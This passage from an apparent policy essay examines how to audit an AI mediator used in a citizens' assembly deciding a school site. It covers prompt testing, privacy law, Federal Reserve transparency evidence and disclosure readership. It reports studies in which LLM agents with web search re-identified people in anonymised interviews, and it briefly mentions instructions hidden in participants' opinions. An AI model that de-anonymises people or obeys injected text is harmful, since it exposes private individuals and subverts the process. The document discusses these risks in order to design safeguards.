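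The result for the other model is inconclusive. Running each version 400 times would halve the margin of error to about 6.5 points, enough to confirm a difference of 11 points if it persisted. With only 30 responses per prompt, the margin can reach 25 points. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as effective only if it moved the behaviour by at least 50 points, and as ineffective if the change was no more than 15. A 20-point shift in framing would fall between those limits but could easily decide a close vote.

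These tests explain why the process usually opens with housing. The assembly received a heritage statement, a one-in-ten result. The best available explanation for a single result like that may be the random numbers. A reviewer can say which changes would have made heritage more likely, but can't single out one of them as the reason it appeared.

Each change should also alter as little else as possible. Deleting a line shortens the prompt, so the reviewer should also try replacing it with a harmless line of similar length. Switching models changes all the weights at once, so a different result wouldn't show whether the new model emphasizes housing more or follows the definition of common ground more strictly. Trivial rewordings have changed the decisions of groups of AI agents, so the reviewer needs to test a few for comparison. If one of them moves housing by 15 points, the briefing's effect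 looks much less interesting.

Testing elements separately can miss causes that work together. Suppose that in another assembly both the definition of common ground and the council briefing push the mediator towards housing, and either is enough by itself. The number of housing openings in 100 runs might be:

| | Briefing included | Briefing removed |
|---|---|---|
| Definition included | 60 | 57 |
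| Definition deleted | 58 | 15 |

A reviewer who removed one element at a time would see drops of two and three points and conclude that neither mattered, though together they account for 45 points. In other cases, an effect requires both elements. Removing either would then eliminate the whole effect, and a reviewer who added the two results would count it twice.

Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests of explanations for changing only one concept at a time, and allow up to two features to differ in their own. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten elements have 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations. A more practical approach is to remove all the suspicious elements together, then put them back one by one. In the table, restoring either element to the stripped-down version raises housing from 15 to nearly 60, an effect the separate deletions missed. This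 approach would not catch every interaction, but it needs only a few more sets of runs.

Finding what caused a framing also doesn't necessarily reveal a fault. If the reviewer deleted all 35 opinions that mention housing, the housing openings would probably disappear, which is how a mediator ought to behave.

### Human chairs and public reasons

Someone who runs citizens' assemblies might find all this excessive. A human chair who opens with heritage may not know why, and people often give tidy reasons for choices they made on instinct. If we accept that from people, they might argue, we should stop looking for causes inside an AI mediator and instead ask for reasons that members can dispute in public.

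In a single assembly, members can largely judge a framing by the reason given for it. "We begin with heritage because 48 of you mentioned it" is a claim they can check and challenge. One member might reply that two people disputed it, and another that popularity is a poor measure of importance. Neither needs to understand the model to make these objections, and learning that rounding noise tipped the model's choice would not help them decide who is right.

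A contractor can give a respectable reason for almost any opening. In the school-site opinions, heritage is the most widely mentioned consideration, housing is the only one nobody disputes, and money affects every taxpayer in the town, including those who weren't drawn for the assembly. A contractor can therefore pick the framing first and find a reason afterwards. The reason constrains the contractor only if members agree on it before the mediator drafts anything, for instance by deciding that the most widely mentioned consideration will go first.

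Publishing the reasons for a framing also does little to protect against a small bias repeated across many assemblies. Suppose 200 assemblies are debating the future of public land, and 40 are so evenly divided that the opening sentence decides the vote. If each has a different chair and the chairs' leanings are unrelated, those 40 will split about evenly for and against housing. If all 200 use the same AI mediator and it consistently favours housing, all 40 will vote for housing. Human chairs are not fully independent, since some train together or work for the same firm, but they are unlikely to share a leaning as closely as copies of one model do.

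Each of those 40 statements could come with a sound reason, and members of a single assembly would have no grounds for suspicion. Someone would have to compare the assemblies, then test the shared mediator by varying how many people mention each consideration and checking whether the statement's opening changes with those numbers. That is a lot of work for one school site, but careful tests on a few typical subjects could serve every town that uses the same model version and prompt.

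## What publishing logs costs in privacy and candour

To find out why the school-site statement opened with heritage, a reviewer needs the members' opinions as well as the prompt. The members live in the town. One may have criticised a former headteacher, and another may rent a flat from the council whose plans they attacked. If the contractor publishes the full log, their neighbours can read it, and members who know this in advance may write more cautiously.

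### Identifying someone without a name

The contractor can delete the names in a few minutes, but people describe themselves as they argue. A member might write that she retired from the school ten years ago and, as a grandmother, would like a hall for toddler groups. A reader can tell that the writer is a woman, probably over 65, who used to work at the school.

Say half of the 60 members are women, a fifth are over 65 and a tenth are former staff. If these traits are independent of one another, the expected number of members with all three is

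60 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6

Each member then has a 1% chance of fitting the description. The chance that the writer is the only one of the 60 members who fits it is 0.99^59, or 55%. If she also mentions something true of one member in ten, such as living near the school gates, that chance rises to 94%.

The traits are probably not independent. Primary schools employ mostly women, and former staff tend to be older than average, so three or four of the six might fit. That makes the writer harder to pick out, but a reader who knows those women may need only one more clue, such as a mention of the kitchen.

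The other members and their families would know who was in the assembly, even if a stranger wouldn't. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, covers this situation in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The guidelines give the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. They list friends, colleagues and neighbours among those who might identify someone, because these people may already have the missing information.

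Some features that make a log useful to reviewers also make it easier to recognise the members who wrote the entries. A permanent identifier, for example, lets a neighbour combine the clues in a member's opinion with those in her critique. An exact submission time can identify the last person in the room to finish writing. The reward model's predictions are also sensitive, because they estimate how much each member would like each draft, even if the member never said so.

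### Identification by language models

Identifying the author of an anonymous text used to take skill and patience. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) recounts Latanya Sweeney's calculation in 2000 that ZIP code, sex and date of birth were enough to single out about 87% of Americans. That kind of matching needed structured data, whereas language models can work from ordinary prose. In work first released in 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from scattered hints. Models with web search can now go on to look for the writer's name.

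The closest real case to a published deliberation log is a set of 1,250 interviews that Anthropic released in December 2025. An AI had interviewed professionals about their use of AI, and the company had removed some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. One model picked out 24 that mentioned published work. Another searched the web for publications matching each description and rated its confidence in each match. Li checked the seven interviews with top-rated matches by hand and accepted six. Some of the works were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee outright. Each attempt cost less than 50 US cents and took about four minutes.

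The interviewees had criticised collaborators and admitted doubts about their own technical skills. Li asked Anthropic to take the data down and seek consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and described its redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. Participants could reasonably have taken that as a promise of anonymity. A council that promises only to remove names should explain that this does not guarantee anonymity.

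Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, whose identities they could confirm because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model first summarised each person's posts and removed names, handles and links. The agent, which could search the web, then correctly named 226 users (67%) and gave the wrong name for 25, so nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each profile cost between $1 and $4. These users had not been hiding, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. On the Anthropic data, the agent correctly identified nine of the 33 scientists they tried, as far as a manual check could establish.

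In a more recent experiment of their own, from October 2026, Wen and Li had a model write 822 synthetic interviews based on facts that real people had shared about themselves on Reddit and linked websites, so they knew who each subject was. The five best configurations of models each identified 47% to 48% of the subjects. High-confidence answers from the six strongest configurations were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker could easily discard most of the bad guesses. Three models with downloadable weights still identified 15% to 28% of the subjects without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

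These figures probably overstate what a stranger could do with the school-site log. Most of the subjects had an unusually large public record, and people drawn by lot usually have less. Wen and Li also searched for matches to all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews and found 43 (3.4%) that survived several rounds of checking. At that rate, strangers could identify about two of the 60 members. None of the experiments measured how often a neighbour could recognise someone, though in a small town that is probably the greater risk.

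Wrong guesses also do harm, because a resident could be blamed for an opinion someone else wrote. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer, 81.6% of the time it named a specific person who had nothing to do with the interview.

### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats political opinions, like health and religion, as a special category of data. To process them, an organisation needs both an ordinary legal basis and one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent. The UK kept much the same rules after leaving the EU. A view on what a council should do with public land could well count as a political opinion, and a member who explains that she can't climb the building's stairs has disclosed something about her health.

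The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so a contractor has an incentive to call the log anonymous. The EDPB draft would make that difficult. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), consultation on it ran until 30 October 2026, so the details may change. The chance of identification does not have to be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice. Data count as anonymous if they meet three criteria:

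- **No record isolation:** no unique combination of traits belongs to a single person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can connect the data to other information about the same person.
- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to work out something about a particular person that general knowledge would not have revealed.

Data that fail one criterion need further analysis and may still be anonymous. The draft suggests that answers to an opinion survey are likely to meet the linkage criterion if they contain no demographic details. Free-text opinions about a local school often contain such details because people volunteer them.

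Whether a log is anonymous can also depend on who holds it. A log without names might be anonymous to a distant university but not to the town's residents. If the council publishes the log, it has to be anonymous to everyone who might read it, including investigative journalists. If one of the 60 members is recognisable, the council must treat the whole log as personal data unless it handles that member's record separately. A promise by readers not to identify anyone would help only a little, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one.

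If the council relies on consent, members must be free to refuse, so it should let them take part without publishing their words. Consent would be hard to call free if the council admitted only people who accepted publication. Members can also withdraw consent later. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) state that when someone withdraws consent to storage, the organisation must delete or anonymise the data. The council can delete its own copy but can't retrieve copies that other people have downloaded.

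A council could instead rely on its public duties as the legal basis. Members would then have a right to object rather than a right to withdraw consent. The GDPR exempts some public-interest archives from erasure, so a record office might have a better case for keeping the log than a contractor would.

Erasure conflicts with a log that nobody can alter. If each entry's hash depends on its text, deleting a member's opinion leaves an entry that nobody can verify. The EDPB's guidelines are mainly for databases shared among many organisations, and parts of them do not apply to a chain that one contractor runs. The EDPB suggests that the safeguards could still be useful there. It does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the law.

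The contractor can avoid most of the conflict by keeping members' text out of the chain from the start:

1. For each opinion, it generates a long random number, called a salt.
2. It hashes the opinion and the salt together, and puts only that hash in the chain.
3. It stores the opinion and the salt elsewhere, so that a reviewer can check them against the hash.
4. If the member withdraws, it deletes both.

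The chain stays valid because it never contained the text. As with the committed prompt, the random number stops anyone from confirming a guess by hashing it, which matters for an opinion as short as "Sell it". The EDPB considers even a salted hash personal data while the contractor keeps the original. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the final text for giving too little guidance on when hashing amounts to anonymisation, so the hash's legal status is uncertain once the original is deleted.

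Reviewers still lose evidence when a member withdraws an opinion. They can't repeat the original run exactly, and if the new statement differs, they can't tell whether the cause is the missing opinion or a false log. If both members who called the old building an eyesore withdrew, reviewers could no longer tell from the log why the statement from the common-ground prompt left out heritage. The council can limit this loss by having a reviewer repeat the run and record the result soon after the assembly, before anyone withdraws.

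### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on how publication affects what people say comes from a very different group, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help prepare the minutes, and members believed the tapes were erased afterwards. In October 1993, after pressure from politicians, the committee's chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes first and kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and all future ones after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said once they expected readers.

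Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told a congressional committee that publishing the record of the Fed's policy meetings might reduce it to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He said that members needed to test half-formed ideas on one another.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use this natural experiment. They modelled committee members who care about their careers, compared their incentives to disagree in public and in private, and tested the model on a new dataset drawn from the committee's deliberations. According to the summary by Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, members became less likely to voice dissent from the chair after the change.

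It was sensible to study what members said as well as how they voted, because votes alone would hide much of their disagreement. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes a committee whose members often disagree but usually present a united front. Its final decision has historically followed the chair's preference much more closely than any other member's.

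Hansen and colleagues looked for benefits as well as harm. They measured how much each member said and used a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, to estimate how much of each speech was about each subject. After the change, meetings became less interactive, more scripted and more focused on numbers.

The economy was changing too, and that alone could have altered the conversation. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with experienced ones, whose reputations were already established and who had less to prove:

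effect = (newer members after − before) − (experienced members after − before)

Suppose newer members went from ten interjections a meeting to six, while experienced members went from ten to nine. The estimated effect would be a loss of three interjections a meeting, which is the newer members' drop of four minus the experienced members' drop of one. This subtraction removes the influence of a recession if it affects both groups equally. It also removes any caution that publication caused equally in everyone, so the method could understate the total effect.

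The results differed between the two main parts of the meeting. In the first, where members discuss the state of the economy and can prepare what they will say, newer members used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics. In the second, where members debate what to do and have to respond to one another, newer members made fewer interjections, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

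To weigh the gain in preparation against the loss of dissent, Hansen and colleagues calculated an influence score, adapting Google's method for ranking web pages. Members score highly if their colleagues take up their topics, particularly if those colleagues are influential themselves. Newer members became more influential after the change, especially over Greenspan, which suggests that their remarks contained more information. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain was at least as important as the loss. But the score tracks what people talked about and doesn't show whether the committee set better interest rates.

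### Would residents behave like central bankers?

Both studies attribute the change to career concerns. Committee members speak under their own names, and future employers may judge their expertise by what they say. A retired cook who writes 100 words about a school site has no future employers to consider. She also writes in private, before she has seen anyone else's view, so she has no chair to defer to. Her opinion is more like the prepared remarks at a Federal Reserve meeting than the debate that follows. Publication might lead her to take more care, perhaps by checking what the roof repairs would cost.

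She may have other reasons to be cautious, such as protecting a friendship or a tenancy. The economic models also predict that people who are unsure of their own expertise will conform, and few residents are experts on land use. Publishing logs would have less effect in a consultation like Bowling Green's, where residents voted on one another's ideas and so already knew that others would read what they wrote.

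Even a little self-censorship could change the school-site result. Under the common-ground prompt, housing came first only because a few members disputed each of the other considerations. If the two who called the old building an eyesore kept quiet for fear that their neighbours would recognise them, nobody would dispute heritage, and 46 members would still mention it. The statement would then open with heritage and the hall would win instead of homes, but a reviewer with the complete log would find nothing wrong.

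The Federal Reserve evidence applies better to the contractor and the council's officers, who have careers and are identified in the log by name or role. An officer who expects residents to read the reason for an approval may write something more useful than "clear and positive". Officers may also settle awkward matters in unlogged conversations.

Researchers could directly measure how publication affects residents' candour. A council could tell a random half of an assembly that it will publish their opinions without names, and tell the other half that only a reviewer will see theirs. It could then compare how many people in each half dispute a popular view. One assembly of 60 would be too small, so several councils would have to pool their results, and each would have to keep both promises.

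### Publicity and the quality of argument

The political theorist Simone Chambers has written that publicity can both improve an argument and damage it. People who must defend a proposal publicly have to give reasons, and they can't easily rely on reasons that serve only themselves. But in front of a large audience, speakers may resort to slogans and flattery, and find it harder to admit that an opponent has a point. Some privacy can therefore improve deliberation. In comments to the news site IVN, however, Chambers described a struggle between the public's need to know and representatives' wish to get on with business, and said that those who deliberate in private must justify doing so.

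*Secret Government* (2021) goes further and argues that legislators should deliberate behind closed doors. Its proposal depends on outside checks and a particular way of choosing participants, so it does not defend ordinary secrecy.

An AI mediator changes the balance because members write to it alone. They have no audience to please, though publication could give them one, and nobody challenges what they write. In a live discussion, someone might ask a member who wants to sell the land what the council would do with the money. In a process like the Habermas Machine's, other members see that member's argument only if the mediator includes it in a statement. They therefore have a strong interest in knowing what the mediator did with the opinions, and a weaker one in knowing who wrote them.

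The case for publishing someone's words also depends on their power. Legislators act for voters, who can reasonably ask what their legislators said. A member drawn by lot has no constituents and only one vote in 60, while the contractor can influence all 60 votes. The case for publishing the contractor's instructions and edits is therefore much stronger than the case for publishing a resident's opinion.

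### What each remedy hides from reviewers

A council that wants to protect members can publish an edited log, wait, or restrict who sees it. Many organisations start with software that masks names, places and dates. Wen and Li tried this and several stronger edits on 143 interviews that at least one model had already identified. The figures are averages over 12 configurations of models:

| Version of the interview | Subjects identified |
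|---|---|
| Original | 75.1% |
| Names and similar details masked | 62.0% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Risky passages removed | 35.1% |
| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |

Masking is weak protection. One model, Kimi K3, still identified 85.3% of the subjects after masking. Ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a date, can identify someone but contain few names to mask. False details worked best on average, but some models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. A log with deliberate errors would also be unreliable as evidence.

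Wen and Li trained a small model on records of earlier attacks so that it would remove only the phrases likely to reveal someone's identity. It cut just 2.6% of the text, but even small cuts can remove details a reviewer needs. If "As caretaker for twenty years, I saw asbestos in the roof" became "I saw asbestos in the roof", the reviewer could no longer judge whether the mediator should have taken the warning more seriously. An exact re-run would also be impossible, because the input would have changed.

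Careful paraphrasing can protect people better than ordinary masking. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested it on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an AI agent had identified. After ordinary masking, three attacking models each identified between 26 and 40 of the interviewees. With a method that looks for the clues peculiar to each interview and rewrites only those passages, they identified between zero and seven.

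The rewritten interviews kept more than 96% of the facts about what people said, but only 72% to 76% of the links between those facts and the speaker's background. A reviewer could probably still check whether the mediator had left out the asbestos, but would find it harder to check whether it had neglected older members. Paraphrasing can also remove an instruction that a participant hid in an opinion, since such attacks often depend on the exact words. The paraphrasing software also affects how opinions are framed, so it needs its own log.

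Delaying publication does not fully protect candour, since the Federal Reserve's members changed how they spoke despite a five-year delay. It doesn't protect identities for long either, because the EDPB and Li both expect identification to become easier as technology improves and more information appears online. After five years, a reviewer could in principle still find every fault visible in the log, but by then the provider might have retired the model and flats might already have been built on the school site.

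Another option is to give the full log to a few vetted reviewers. They can look for any problem, including lost critiques and hidden instructions, but the public has to trust them. The council should not choose them alone, and could let supporters of each option nominate one. Reviewers should read the log on a machine the council controls, because pasting the opinions into a commercial chatbot would pass them to another company. Members would not be able to check whether a summary distorted their own comments, but the contractor can fix that by giving each member their own entries and the passages that cite those entries.

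The contractor could also publish only the AI's side: the prompt, the council briefing, the model version, the settings, every draft and every staff edit. That would expose the blunt prompt, the 22 runs and the project manager's change to the sentence about housing. It would not show which option the common-ground prompt favoured, because that depends on the members' opinions. Someone would have to check the drafts before publication, since the mediator may have repeated a detail that identifies a member.

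Instead of withholding the scores completely, the contractor could publish the totals needed to find the winner. The Schulze method uses only the number of predicted ballots that rank each draft above each other one, which for sixteen drafts means totals for 120 pairs. Anyone could then confirm the winner without seeing any individual member's predicted preferences. The counts behind the common-ground rule are harder to publish safely. Statistical offices often hide very small numbers to protect people, but this rule depends on whether there are zero objectors or one.

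| What the public receives | Faults that outsiders could miss |
|---|---|
| Log with risky passages removed | Too little weight given to a member's experience; mismatches that only an exact re-run would reveal |
| Paraphrased opinions | Instructions hidden in a member's text; misquotation; neglect of one group |
| Full log after five years | Faults that only tests on a retired model would reveal |
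| Findings of vetted reviewers | Anything the reviewers overlook or leave out |
| The AI's side only | Lost contributions; views dropped from summaries; invented support; the option that a rule favoured |

For the school site, I would combine the last two.

The council would publish the AI's side of the log and the 120 totals before the vote, while independent reviewers read the full log and each member received their own entries. Members could separately agree to have their opinions published, after reading the exact text that would appear. The published opinions would come only from volunteers, who may be more confident or less critical than the rest, so outsiders could not use them to judge whether the mediator had represented the whole assembly fairly.

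## Who reads the disclosures and what follows from them

The school-site council could publish every prompt, draft and edit, appoint its reviewers, and still hold the vote exactly as it would have otherwise. Members might never open the files. A reviewer might find the 22 runs but be unable to report them to anyone with the power to act.

The accounting scholar Michael Power described this kind of problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditing had spread through British public life without much evidence that it worked. Auditors increasingly checked whether an organisation had a system for monitoring itself, instead of examining its work. The book's subtitle is *Rituals of Verification*, because an audit can reassure people even if nobody learns anything from it.

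In "Seeing without knowing" (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raised similar doubts about opening up algorithms and listed ten limits of transparency. People may see a fault but have no power to make anyone correct it. An organisation can release so much material that the important part is hard to find. People can also see inside a system without understanding it.

Neither work shows that a particular disclosure is useless, but both suggest warning signs. A council should suspect that its disclosure is only a ritual if nobody opens the files, if nobody can act on what is in them, or if trust rises regardless of what they contain.

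*Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) sets a similar test for the terms companies attach to their products. Disclosure has to make more people read the terms, and reading has to affect what they decide. For the school site, if half of the 60 members read the contractor's page and a tenth of those readers changed their vote, three votes would change. The hall won with 33, so losing three would leave it one short of a majority. If only one member read the page, the result would probably stay the same.

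### What people ask for and what they open

Most people say they want to see system prompts. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, surveyed 109 people after explaining what a system prompt is and showing them real examples. Of these, 67.9% definitely wanted some transparency, 21.1% said it depended on the situation, and 11% wanted none. Most (72.5%) also accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks.

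The participants were fairly keen users of AI (44% used it at least once a day), so an assembly drawn by lot might be less interested. They also disagreed about what they wanted to see, with 27% choosing the complete prompt, the most popular option, and 23% choosing a summary, which came next. The top reason for wanting transparency was trust, which the survey worded as "To feel confident the system is being transparent about how it works". A person can feel that confidence because a prompt is available, without reading it.

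Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail software shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those who did read only a small part of it. Marotta-Wurgler reports in NYU Law's *Focusing on the Fine Print* that more prominent contracts did not attract significantly more readers.

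Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) had 543 people sign up for an invented social network. About 74% skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read. At an ordinary speed, people can read about 300 words in 73 seconds, so 300 words is a useful limit for the page a council gives its members.

Offering money in a document that nobody reads does not attract readers. *The No-Reading Problem* (2014) recounts that the software company PC Pitstop offered a possible payment in its licence terms, and four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000.

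Assembly members would probably read more than software shoppers do, because they have set aside time to decide something and have a vote, whereas a shopper can't change the licence and rarely suffers from it. The shopping figures are still a reason not to assume that people will read disclosures linked from the council's website.

### Who visits a public register of algorithms

Public registers are a closer comparison, because governments publish them for citizens. The UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) helps public bodies publish information about the algorithmic tools they use in decisions affecting the public. The Dutch government runs a similar national register. In 2023, the responsible state secretary told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that just over 10,000 people had visited the register since it opened, or about 400 a week, in a country of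 nearly 18 million. The figure excludes visits to separate registers that some public bodies run, and it doesn't show how many visitors read an entry.

Most people may not know that such registers exist. In May 2023 Amsterdam's research department invited 200 members of its survey panel to answer questions about the city's algorithms, and 99 did. openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam* reports that 94% had never heard of the city's register. After a short explanation, 39% said they would use it and 45% were unsure. By contrast, 90% wanted to be able to contest a decision made with an algorithm. One respondent pointed out that the register would be useful only to someone who already knew an algorithm had been involved.

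The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows that the national register (Algoritmeregister in Dutch) grew from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,421 in April 2026. More entries don't necessarily mean better ones. In user research for the register, the first improvement listed was fewer empty or badly completed fields. An organisation can meet the requirement to register by filling in half a form, and its entry still adds to the total.

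However, the register does have some readers. The Dutch government (2025) wrote to parliament in September 2025 that public bodies, supervisors and researchers were increasingly using it, although the government had built it mainly for citizens. Reading such records is part of these people's jobs, and reaching them is hardly a failure, provided they can act on what they read.

### Trust that may not depend on the contents

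An increase in members' trust in the mediator after a disclosure is reassuring only if a bad record would have lowered that trust. Otherwise, the council may mistake the increase for evidence that the disclosure worked.

In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues gave participants short fictional accounts of how representatives had made decisions in schools. Openness made participants more willing to accept the procedure, but representatives could also gain acceptance by deciding in private and carefully justifying the decision afterwards. An open process did better than this only when the discussion came close to a deliberative ideal.

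People gave extra credit for a high-quality open discussion, so the content mattered somewhat. This is awkward for a council, because it implies that a well-written explanation might earn the contractor as much acceptance as a complete log. The participants had no underlying record to check, so the experiment can't show how many would have noticed a false explanation.

Participants may also trust an AI mediator because they misunderstand its design choices, such as how it ranks statements and how its developers tuned the model. The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggested this about the Habermas Machine in a letter to *Science* in May 2025, according to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*. Those choices matter because different voting procedures can produce very different collective choices from the same inputs,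 and changing the model's parameters would change which statements it selects as most representative, according to a passage quoted by mattdpearce in *What if everybody argued at the same time?* The school-site result also depended on the rule used, since heritage won on average ratings and money won under the worst-off rule.

Tessler and colleagues reported that participants rated the machine's statements as more "unbiased" than those of human mediators. The system did not show participants the other members' opinions, so they could judge whether a statement sounded balanced and treated their own view fairly, but not whether it treated the others fairly. The rating is therefore weak evidence of neutrality. It fits Cohen and Kugelberg's explanation well but doesn't prove it, because the machine's statements may really have been less biased.

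Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people overestimate a machine's objectivity. In one study in *For Me or Against Me?*, participants saw an AI assistant that made decisions about them as fairer than a human research assistant. The researchers tested whether people thought the AI was more objective and less emotional. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, however, a chatbot argued with participants about their beliefs, and those told it was an AI rated it as less neutral than those told it was human, by about half a standard deviation.

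Among people told that the chatbot was an AI, though, those who tended to think of machines as objective also rated it as more neutral (a correlation of 0.51) and changed their beliefs more (0.33). Cohen and Kugelberg's worry may therefore apply only to some members of an assembly. A plain account of the scoring rule would be most useful to those members, but they might be less likely than others to feel they need to read it.

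Researchers could test both worries in a rehearsal on an invented question. Before the session, half the members would receive a page describing one run with a rule agreed in advance. The others would receive an equally polished page that mentions 22 runs without giving a reason for them. If average trust rises from 5 to 7 out of 10 in both halves, the page is reassuring people without informing them. If it rises to 7 in one half and falls to 3 in the other, members are reacting to what the page says. The rehearsal should not affect a real vote, and the researchers should explain the false page afterwards.

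### Disclosure to a buyer that can withhold payment

A government that buys an AI system has more power than someone clicking through a licence, because it can refuse to pay. The US government began to use this power in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memorandum M-26-04). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, issued the memo on 11 December 2025. It requires agencies to write two principles into new contracts for language models. The models must be truthful and ideologically neutral.

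Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. System prompts belong to an optional "enhanced" tier, which an agency may request if it needs more information about a planned use. This tier also includes any prompts, filters or further training added by a vendor that did not develop the model, such as a school-site contractor.

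OMB tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. It also advises them, where practicable, to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued on 8 May 2026, includes a contract clause for cases where a contractor materially fails to comply. The government can send a written notice, and the contractor then has a fixed period to submit and carry out a plan, which may include redoing the work at its own expense. If the contractor does not do so, the government can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure for future bids or end the contract.

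This is much stronger than a published file and a comment form, but the clause has gaps that would matter for a mediator. At the government's request, the contractor must provide information "sufficient to describe" the system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour, but not their exact text. A contractor could accurately describe the common-ground prompt as "instructions to begin with shared concerns" and leave out the four words that decided the vote. The contractor must also give notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies and content moderation, but that list omits system prompts. A council that borrows the clause should ask for the full text of the prompts and every change to it.

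The Department of Energy has also, for now, excluded its management and operating contracts, which cover most of its national laboratories. It plans further guidance because applying the rules to research is complicated.

All this information goes to the agency, and the public may never see it. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises OMB for this and for letting vendors evaluate their own models. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", even though most of the big developers already had contracts. Users' complaints usually go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down.

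Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had lobbied for stricter rules, so these are an advocate's criticisms, but one example is hard to dismiss. It shows that a buyer's power to withhold payment is of little use if the buyer doesn't want to use it. A coalition that included the centre warned OMB that using Grok would violate the order behind the memo, and cited Grok's "white genocide" replies. A White House official had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". As of March 2026, according to Hickok, the administration had not acted and was expanding its use of Grok.

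The school-site council is also a buyer, and some of its officers may prefer the hall. If only those officers received the disclosures, they could discover the 22 runs and still pay the bill because they liked the result.

### Asking for records that officials would rather not release

Members of the public can ask for records themselves under freedom of information laws. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for public oversight of algorithms, asked for the prompts that German ministers had sent to chatbots, and describes what happened in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*

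The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used AI chatbots in his capacity as minister. But he had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used them for one to two hours a day to structure his thoughts, typically over four or five rounds with the model. AlgorithmWatch doubted that this fell outside his job. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, and the chancellery's answer was overdue when AlgorithmWatch wrote.

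*New Scientist* had more success with an earlier request in the UK, obtaining the ChatGPT prompts of the technology secretary, Peter Kyle. There were only seven, and in one he asked which podcasts to appear on. The government then rejected broader requests for prompts as "vexatious".

The school-site contractor could use the same distinction to keep trial runs on a personal account out of the log. To prevent this, the contract should require the log to include any use of AI on the members' opinions or the ballot's wording, whichever account is used.

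Even a legal deadline doesn't guarantee an answer in time. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights organisation, asked the country's ten largest cities for their impact assessments of algorithms. Eight missed the statutory deadline for a decision on the request. The researchers think the cities were poorly prepared to share such documents. A late answer, even an honest one, is of almost no use to an assembly that has already voted.

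### Public scores for AI companies

Publicity might be enough if companies care about their reputations. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a partial test of this, because its team reads what AI companies disclose and publishes a score out of 100 for each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the average for 13 companies was about 40 in 2025, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.

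The average fell partly because the team changed its criteria in 2025 and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. But some companies also disclosed less. Meta, for example, published no technical report for Llama 4. The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, so public scoring may have helped for a time.

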